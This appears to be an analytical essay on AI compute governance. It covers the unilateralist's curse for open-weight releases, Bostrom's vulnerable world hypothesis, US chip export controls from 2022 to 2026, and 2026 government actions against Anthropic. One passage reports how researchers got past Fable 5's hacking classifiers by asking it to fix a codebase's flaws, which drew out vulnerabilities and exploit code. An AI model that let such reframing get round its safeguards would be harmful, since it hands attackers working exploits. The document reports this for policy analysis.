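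Publishing a model's weights takes hardly any compute, so anyone with a copy can do it, including a disgruntled employee or a thief. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that the release is permanent and that users can readily remove the safety measures. Because a release can't be undone, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts great weight on what developers do beforehand. The unilateralist's curse is most serious here because a moderate number of agents can each do something permanent.

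The model also assumes that these agents share a single goal, which they do not. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) lists developers in several countries that favour open weights, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, and it links Mistral's policy to the French aim of sovereignty in AI. A developer that expects a commercial or national advantage may publish a model even if it believes the world will be worse off. The formula leaves out these motives, so it probably understates how often harmful releases happen.

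On the other hand, the first release of a capability matters much more than later ones. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, other open models were already doing about as well on questions about biological risk, so keeping the model closed would have withheld little of that capability. This is a fair argument for the second publisher, but not for the first. The first release also lets everyone with suitable hardware decide whether to remove the safeguards and what to do with the model afterwards, so $N$ may jump from a handful to many thousands.

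Joining a permissionless training network is more like casting a vote than acting alone. Thousands of people may take part without anyone's approval, but none of them can train the model alone, so a run goes ahead only if enough of them join. Suppose 100 people own suitable machines and each has a 16% chance of wrongly joining a harmful run. If the run needs 10 of them, it will go ahead about 96% of the time. If it needs 30, the chance is less than one in a thousand. Honest, independent errors are therefore unlikely to start a harmful run that needs most of the network.

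Paying contributors weakens this protection, since people who join to earn tokens may not ask what the network is training. The protection also weakens after training if every contributor holds a complete copy of the weights, because any one of them can then release the model without the broad agreement needed to train it.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a remedy. Under this principle, people who want to serve the common good, and who could carry out or block an act alone, should become less willing to do so, enough that the group no longer acts too often or too rarely. One way to follow the principle is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may resolve the disagreement, but it is difficult when people don't know who the others are, or when the evidence is itself dangerous.

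Agents who can't talk to each other can still correct their own estimates. A careful bidder at an auction asks what the item is probably worth if her bid is the highest, and bids less. Similarly, an agent can ask how good the act is likely to be if everyone else thinks it a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues work this out for a case in which true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, with errors as before. An agent should then act only if her estimate exceeds 0.54 when two agents could act, or 1 when four could. For four agents, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 lowers the chance that someone carries out an act with a true value of −1 from about 50% to 9%, while an act worth +1 still happens 94% of the time. The method takes few resources if people can apply it, but it requires a guess at $N$ and more statistical discipline than most people have.

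The remaining option is for agents to keep their own opinions but let the group, or someone it trusts, decide what to do. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, though nobody would accept it. A majority vote is more practical. With five agents, it lowers the chance of the harmful act from 58% to 3%. Scientists have also restrained themselves by agreement. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until scientists agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

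Unlike the microbiologists, most of the people who might publish or misuse an AI model don't know one another. Obeying the law is simpler, but if each developer follows only its own country's law, the most permissive country decides for everyone, and the curse applies to states instead of companies.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who could have acquired the ability but chose not to, which skews the result towards enthusiasts. If only frontier labs voted on whether to release a dangerous model, every voter would already have decided that such models were worth building.

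The 2013 working paper raises a worry that the published article omits. Conformity might make powerful groups more powerful by helping them coordinate. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, where society would prefer that each boss do as he pleases and the cartel fall apart. A few labs that defer to one another about releases could be avoiding the curse or forming a cartel, and outsiders might struggle to tell which.

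### Replies to the curse, and its mirror image

The curse matters even in a small group, since five agents are enough for a 58% chance of a harmful act. Decentralists therefore can't dismiss it by replying that few organisations are able to train dangerous models. Members of a small group do at least know who the others are and can talk to them, an advantage that a permissionless network lacks by design.

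A better reply is that agents learn from one another. Someone who sees nineteen colleagues hold back has good evidence that they expect harm, provided she knows that they could have acted and weren't waiting for someone else to go first. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, adds that institutions often do this learning for people. A researcher who finds a promising but risky drug molecule should usually pass it on to later trials, which exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such protections are missing, as with rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He considers future AI an example of all three.

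Bostrom and colleagues concede that following the principle throughout history might not have made the world better, because much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, builds on this concession. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who campaigned for handwashing, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false. The essay argues that social pressure, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already discourage people from acting alone, so another rule in favour of deference would mostly slow progress. It makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but claims that people already understand the dangers there and that altruists acting alone are a minor factor. The hydrogen bomb article is evidence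 against that claim. Bostrom and colleagues answer the general historical objection by suggesting that the curse may have been useful in the past because it offset excessive deference, but that scientists today are much less deferential.

The reply that helps decentralists most is that, in the same model, a good act is more likely to be wrongly blocked when more parties can veto it. Suppose an act has a true value of +1 and any one of $N$ parties can block it. The most pessimistic estimate then determines whether the act goes ahead, and the chance that somebody wrongly blocks it is 16% for one party, 58% for five and 97% for twenty. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse with the sign reversed, and mention the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council.

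Such vetoes are possible at many points in the supply of AI compute. A good project that depends on one lithography company, one foundry, one chip designer and one cloud company would fail half the time if each company independently misjudged good projects at the 16% rate. The same applies to governments if any one of them can take a model off the market for everybody, as the United States in effect did in June 2026. Anyone who opposes unilateral releases because of the curse therefore has reason to doubt unilateral bans as well.

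A mistaken release can't be recalled, whereas a government can lift a mistaken ban. This difference favours caution as long as the government remains willing to correct its mistakes, but a captured government might not be willing.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The curse arises even when everyone means well. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers what happens when some people don't. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that can't be put back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. But the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He argues that if a nuclear bomb could have been made from glass, metal and a battery, different people would have used one to destroy cities.

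Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing grave crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if it badly harmed them too. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

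The arithmetic resembles that of the curse, with $q$, the share of people who would deliberately cause a catastrophe, in place of the error rate $p$. If $q$ is one in a million, the chance that at least one person with the means would cause a catastrophe is 0.1% when a thousand people have the means and 63% when a million do.

Modest restrictions may do little to reduce this danger. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with such motives would lower the risk by perhaps 5 or 10%, because nobody knows, even to within a factor of a thousand, how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. By the same reasoning, halving the number of people with access would help similarly little. To reduce the risk substantially, a restriction has to cut access by a large factor, and keeping a dangerous model's weights closed instead of publishing them could do that.

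If such a technology arrived and its materials were widely available, Bostrom thinks that only extremely effective policing could contain it. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers investigate. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. States would have to build such a system in advance, since the warning might come only hours or days before the harm. He also discusses partial measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service instead of letting anyone buy the machines. Proposals to steer AI developers towards monitored cloud companies follow the same logic.

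Decentralists fear above all that safety arguments will lead to permanent universal surveillance. Bostrom himself calls a surveillance system kept in reserve "turnkey totalitarianism", and warns that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before such a system can operate, but does not say whether the protection would be worth the danger. His argument also supports strong national control less than it may seem to, because he thinks better domestic surveillance could make matters worse when the threat comes from governments with an incentive to strike first.

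The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way. He has yet to see anyone show a data series to support the common claim that small groups can do ever more damage with weapons, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that extreme and unlikely scenarios are a poor guide to policy. Data on past trends would inform the debate, though they could hardly rule out a sudden break with the past. But a hypothesis that no past record can refute is a weak basis for monitoring everyone on Earth. The forum post *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* rejects worldwide surveillance as things stand, partly because it could lock in a totalitarian government, though its author claims little confidence in this conclusion.

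### How much benefit would outweigh the curse

The model makes it possible to compare open publishing with a gatekeeper. Let $B$ be the total benefit if developers publish every beneficial model, and $C$ the total harm if they publish every harmful one. With twenty independent publishers and the error rate used above, the world gets almost all of $B$ and suffers 97% of $C$. A single honest gatekeeper with the same error rate would let through 84% of $B$ and 16% of $C$. Open publishing is better if

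$$B - 0.97C > 0.84B - 0.16C,$$

which means that $B$ has to be more than about five times $C$. Now suppose that the gatekeeper blocks half of the beneficial models in order to protect a favoured company, but stops harmful ones as reliably as before. Open publishing is then better whenever $B$ exceeds $1.6C$. A captured gatekeeper can therefore be worse than the curse, even without becoming a tyrant.

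$N$ is the only quantity in this comparison that is easy to estimate, because compute ownership limits who can train a frontier model and developers announce their open releases. Nobody has measured how often developers misjudge the harm of a release, or how much their errors overlap. Researchers could start by comparing what developers predicted before each release with the misuse that followed. $B$ and $C$ are also unknown. So is the share of people who would use a dangerous model for mass killing, and the one-in-a-million figure is only an assumption. Nobody has measured the gatekeeper's tendency to abuse its position either, but governments and companies have controlled access to chips and models long enough to leave a record of their behavior.

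## The case record: US chip export controls from 2022 to 2026

The American system of export licences for AI chips is the largest compute control in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022 and has rewritten the terms nearly every year, so the system is a good test of the charge of mission creep.

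Growth in the controls doesn't by itself prove the charge, because regulators will extend a rule to close gaps if they care about its purpose. Stronger evidence would be officials changing the purpose they give for the controls, or the government gaining something unrelated to security, such as money. Willingness to relax the controls in return for a trade concession would also count, because it would mean the government either doubted the danger or wanted the concession more.

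According to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the 2018 law's stated policy of restricting exports that would "make a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country". But the law also permits controls for foreign policy reasons, which can cover almost anything one government wants from another.

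### From military chips to a worldwide licence

Officials first justified the controls by citing China's military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced limits on China's ability to buy or make high-end chips "used in military applications". Thea Rozman Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens and said the controls sent a message about "US technological leadership" (DIGITIMES, 2022). *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), by the law firm Covington, describes a "new approach to technology containment" that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had previewed three weeks earlier. None of these statements presents the controls as protection against unsafe AI.

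A year later BIS tightened the rules to stop companies getting round them. It dropped a test based on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and added one for performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. It also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, so that they couldn't buy through foreign subsidiaries. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), licensing now extended to 43 countries. Although the controls had grown a great deal, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo insisted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) that they kept their "clear focus on military applications".

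The purpose of the controls began to broaden in December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) again cited advanced weapons. But Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the new rules as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. Holding back a whole industry is a much larger aim than keeping certain chips out of weapons. Because almost any advanced AI has some military use, officials could pursue the larger aim without changing the justification.

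In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the US chip export control that came closest to the compute governance safety researchers propose. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accept safety and security conditions. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), the rule required licences worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, capped the chips that some could receive, and placed the weights of advanced models under export control.

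Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but kept the older restrictions on China. A new administration gave up this power before anyone had used it, whereas a theory of mission creep would predict that officials hold on to a power of this size.

### Access at a price

Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the 2023 limits. The Trump administration restricted it in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. According to Shorouk News' *لجنة في الكونجرس تنتقد السماح ببيع رقائق إنفيديا للصين*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials argued that Chinese companies could perhaps already obtain chips as good as the H20 or better. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, disagreed in a letter covered by Tom's Hardware's *U.S.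 legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. He wrote that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese companies could make, especially in memory.

By August the government had arranged to take a share of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from these sales. White House spokesman Kush Desai told the news site Semafor that the administration could find "novel ways of raising historic revenue" while protecting national security. Moolenaar warned in Semafor's *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips* (2025) against a precedent that "incentivizes the government to grant licenses".

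The fee has no security function, whether or not Chinese companies can already buy a chip as good as the H20. If they can, the licence protects nothing and the fee only raises revenue. If they can't, the fee doesn't reduce the military risk of selling it to them. The fee is the clearest evidence in the record that the government gained a benefit unrelated to security.

The best evidence of a trade comes from a lesser-known measure, the Affiliates Rule of 29 September 2025. It extended the restrictions on foreign companies on BIS's blacklist, the Entity List, to any company at least half owned by them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in Folha de Pernambuco's *Trump endurece regras para evitar que subsidiárias chinesas acessem chips* that loopholes had long allowed exports that undermined national security. Six weeks later, BIS suspended the rule for a year. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule"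 For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) reports that the suspension followed trade negotiations with China. BIS's notice set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless the bureau extended it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second most advanced chip, and that the government would collect 25% of the proceeds. Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* describes this as a marked break with Biden's policy and that of Trump's first term. The administration replied that the chips were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). But American AI companies were still using them, and Representative Gregory Meeks noted that the Justice Department had recently called H200s "integral to modern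 military applications".

The administration also had a strategic argument. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wanted Chinese companies to keep buying American chips so that Huawei would have less reason to catch up. Farrell and Newman's theory gives this some support, because a chokepoint is useful only while others depend on it. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, called the hope of keeping China dependent "a delusion" in Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China sparks US security* (2025). He said China would build its own industry whatever the United States sold it.

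### The terms of January 2026

On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 and H200 both have a TPP of about 16,000.

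Several conditions concern security. The buyer has to screen its customers, the exporter has to list remote users from China and six other countries, and the older bans on military users still apply. Other conditions protect American customers. Exports of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to users in the United States, delay any American order, or take up foundry capacity that would have served American users. BIS justifies these conditions as necessary to maintain "technological superiority". That goes beyond the military language of 2022 and 2023, although Kendler had mentioned technological leadership at the start.

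The rule's licensing conditions don't mention the government's 25%, which appears to come from a tariff Trump signed the day before. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) explains the tariff as a way to encourage domestic chip production and doesn't mention China. But White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) notes that it applies to imported chips not intended for use in the United States, and EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) adds that importers can't reclaim it when they export the chips. BIS also requires an independent laboratory to test each shipment in the United States before export, so a chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer has to enter the United States, and incur the 25%, before it can go to China.

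The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain the detour. Testing could still have a security purpose, since it can catch chips that exceed the permitted performance. But the requirement also makes every sale taxable, which gives the government a financial reason to keep both the export control and the sales.

### Licences granted, chips not delivered

From December 2025 to May 2026, BIS approved exports of 879,000 H200 and MI325X chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that sellers had asked to ship. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published these figures in November. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, and together they received 31%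 of the approved chips. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and AMD's MI325X is faster, so the approved chips would have amounted to at least 879,000 H100-equivalents. That is about three quarters of the compute that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

Very few of the approved H200s seem to have reached China. Roughly ten companies had clearance by May but had received no chips, and in July Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun in very small numbers. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The approvals are therefore poor evidence of how much compute China gained, though they are good evidence of what the government was willing to allow.

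An American export licence also doesn't oblige Chinese companies to buy American chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, describes the Chinese government's attempt to forgo those chips in order to build up domestic suppliers. Chinese suppliers had 41% of the country's market in 2025, according to the IDC figures. The chokepoint may weaken as Washington uses it, because each restriction gives Chinese customers another reason to support a domestic alternative.

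It is hard to establish how much of the growth the controls caused. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy already sought technological self-reliance. The chokepoint also remains. According to Moolenaar's letter of July 2025, production of Huawei's Ascend 910B was expected to reach only 200,000 chips that year, when American companies planned to deploy over 14 million AI processors.

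Goujon and Reynolds estimate how the compute installed in the United States might compare with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. The table gives the American total as a multiple of the Chinese one.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, Chinese chipmaking grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
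| Strict enforcement, H200 licences withdrawn | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The exact multiples in these scenarios should be given little weight, but the scenarios show where the two sides disagree. For any given rate of Chinese growth, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead. But if strict enforcement turned slow Chinese growth into fast growth, the United States would have five times China's compute in 2030 under either policy. Advocates of strict controls are betting that Beijing will push its chipmakers equally hard either way.

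### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them in other countries. The podcast and newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that overseas rental supplied two fifths of China's AI compute. In November 2026 the Singapore-based company Megaspeed became the focus of a scandal over these rentals and over an executive's personal ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Goujon and Reynolds recount reports that Commerce paused an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. If the reports are right, Nvidia persuaded the regulator not to use its power, which is what economists usually mean by capture.

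Days after Huang resigned, BIS released a 132-page rule. In its announcement, BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule, which was odd because BIS is part of the Commerce Department. The rule's stated aim was to stop "certain foreign actors" from using American computing power against US security and foreign policy interests, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

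The rule requires licences for most advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which BIS considers likely transit points to China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that smugglers would move to other countries unless Washington could see every large purchase. Proposals to check chips' locations are aimed at the same weakness.

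The larger novelty is a worldwide control on rented compute. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the threshold. A licence is necessary if a foreign data centre will give companies with headquarters in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP. That equals about

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16{,}000} = 750$$

At the realistic speed assumed earlier for a 16,000-chip cluster, 750 H100 chips would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 FLOP. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to run models or train small ones, but nowhere near enough to train frontier models. BIS counts linked data centres together, so splitting a training run between connected sites doesn't avoid the limit. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing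 Power* (2026), the licence requirement also applies when someone else uses the rented machines to train models for such companies.

BIS previously thought much of this was outside its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier guidance from the bureau that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything and so fell outside the regulations. BIS even supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. It now maintains that the 2023 rules already prohibited much of this rental business, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly mocks. The new interpretation expands the bureau's reach, but its purpose is still to keep large amounts of compute from Chinese companies, as it has been for years.

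The controls still apply to chips after they are sold, which is the most important detail for decentralists. For example, a data centre owner in Malaysia needs American permission to start renting installed chips to Chinese companies above the threshold, and operators already doing so have 90 days to obtain it. BIS can't shut down a machine in Malaysia, but it can refuse the owner new chips or put the company on the Entity List. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

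The rule leaves commercial interests largely intact at home. It exempts the systems that recommend posts and products on social media and in online shops, a large business for some Chinese companies. It doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, and McGuire expects Chinese customers to move to Northern Virginia unless BIS closes that gap. It also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own phone chips made at TSMC, which McGuire thinks will help Qualcomm, an American competitor, though he denies that this was the purpose. American cloud companies and chip designers may well profit from the rule, but that doesn't establish why officials wrote it.

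China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions violated understandings between Trump and President Xi Jinping and threatened countermeasures. Beijing has its own chokepoint in the minerals used to make chips and weapons, and its controls on rare earths had already put pressure on Washington in 2025. This time it held back and extended a pause in its curbs on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, which also reports that Nvidia reinstated Huang after lobbying by Trump. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips might go on sale in China in two or three years, once they were no longer the best.

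The new rule took effect on 19 November and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) described the new rule as still in force on 2 December. By then BIS had added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to the Entity List.

### Capture, geopolitics or a failure of control

This history is more fairly described as officials capturing a security tool. Some decentralists would call it the capture of a safety tool, and the revenue share and the reported intervention on behalf of Megaspeed do fit the idea of capture. But the controls were hardly a safety tool to begin with. Only the AI Diffusion Rule came close to being one, and the government abandoned it without enforcing it.

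Beijing has long accused Washington of using security as a pretext for economic aims. On that view, the controls were geopolitical from the start and their purpose never shifted, since each new rule was another step in the containment that Covington's lawyers recognised in 2022. This fits the years up to 2024 well, when the controls grew but the target stayed the same, but it fits 2025 poorly. A government determined to contain China whatever the sacrifice wouldn't approve the sale of 879,000 chips to China's largest technology companies, even in return for a quarter of the sale price.

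McGuire and Moolenaar think the controls were sound security policy and that the Trump administration relaxed them for commercial reasons. McGuire says the administration had not enforced the anti-smuggling rules it inherited. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* similarly attributes the lax period to a wish to keep the AI boom going and improve relations with Beijing. On this view, the danger is too little control, and citing the H200 sales as a warning against controlling chips would be perverse.

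This last account explains 2025 and early 2026 best, but it doesn't rule out capture by the government, since officials can turn a power to their own ends by selling permission as well as by refusing it. The revenue share meets the test of an unrelated benefit. Suspending the Affiliates Rule very probably meets the test of a trade, although the negotiations also covered Chinese minerals that American weapons makers need, so part of what the US got in return may have been security. The case that the controls' purpose changed is weaker, because officials cited technological leadership from the first month.

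The evidence for mission creep in the strict sense is therefore weaker than the evidence for capture. The controls reached far more countries and activities in 2026 than in 2022, but mostly for the same purpose. How much the government cared about that purpose changed unpredictably from month to month.

### From foreign buyers to domestic developers

Decentralists mainly fear that a government will use compute to control its own citizens and companies, but these rules all restrict foreigners. Chinese companies have few allies in Congress. BIS can also change export rules without the notice and public comment that American law normally requires of regulators, and it did so in January 2026. A licence requirement for domestic training runs would affect companies with constitutional rights, lobbyists and employees in many congressional districts. They could resist more effectively, though a small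 developer might have few of these advantages.

Congress did push back, but slowly. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that a House committee voted 42 to 2 in January for a bill to require licences for certain chips. But the public learned the number of approvals only in November, six months after the period the figure covered. Domestic licensing would need much faster disclosure for legislators to catch an abuse in time to stop it.

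Other parts of the record carry over more easily to a domestic scheme. The same officials could run it, and they have shown that they will charge for licences and reinterpret an old rule to cover a new activity. Nvidia is an American company, so its influence would carry over too. This record makes a regime in which rich companies buy or negotiate permission while others wait seem more likely than one that shuts developers down. The November rule's exemption for data centres in the United States suggests that Washington has been reluctant to police computing at home. That reluctance has limits, because in June 2026 the government applied export law to Anthropic's models themselves.

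## The case record: US government action against Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift two limits on military use of its Claude AI models. The Commerce Department followed in June with an export order against the company. The Pentagon dispute is better evidence of capture than the Commerce order, which advocates of distributed AI cite as proof of their case.

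### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, who used it to defend software against attack.

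At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

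The letter was an "is-informed" notice, which Commerce uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that Commerce has often used such notices to restrict chip exports to China. Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited export regulations that let BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

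The second ground is hard to reconcile with an order that applied equally to Canadians and Russians. Mayer Brown's lawyers call a worldwide requirement on this basis unprecedented, but accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services.

A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users receive a model's answers but never its weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Commerce could reply that foreign labs can distil a model by training their own on a huge number of its answers. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because, under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable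 form of a program is not an export, even though an expert can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left a court little time to test the legal theory behind them. The department has hardly retreated from that theory, since in November BIS applied export law to remote use of rented chips as well.

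### Why Commerce acted, and what Anthropic changed

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

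Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work and no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. In its tests, three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit. One of the three was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models that the US government cannot shut down by order. If these results are right, the recall denied attackers almost nothing. But the results are Anthropic's own, and the government has not published the analysis behind its decision.

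Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said. He attributed the decision to the government's own evaluation of the risk, and said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter, because is-informed notices, unlike licence decisions, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

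That speed would be valuable if a widely used model turned out to be dangerous, but Commerce also didn't have to convince anyone else before acting. On 18 June 2026, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his evidence. They also asked whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained unrestricted, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first. They requested answers by 26 June.

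On that date Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, 18 days after the original letter, Commerce lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts more harmless programming work. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, it is harder to see why the old ones justified a shutdown.

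Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, report serious flaws quickly, and provide staff and compute for government research. Some of this continued nearly two years of existing cooperation. An executive order of 2 June had already called for a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow that path.

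A scheme backed by such a warning is not really voluntary. OpenAI released its next models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to do so. The charge of mission creep is stronger here than it was for chips, because the government was now using its power over exports to influence how American companies release models at home.

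### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began earlier. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed, mostly undisputed account of it. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the military was using Claude.

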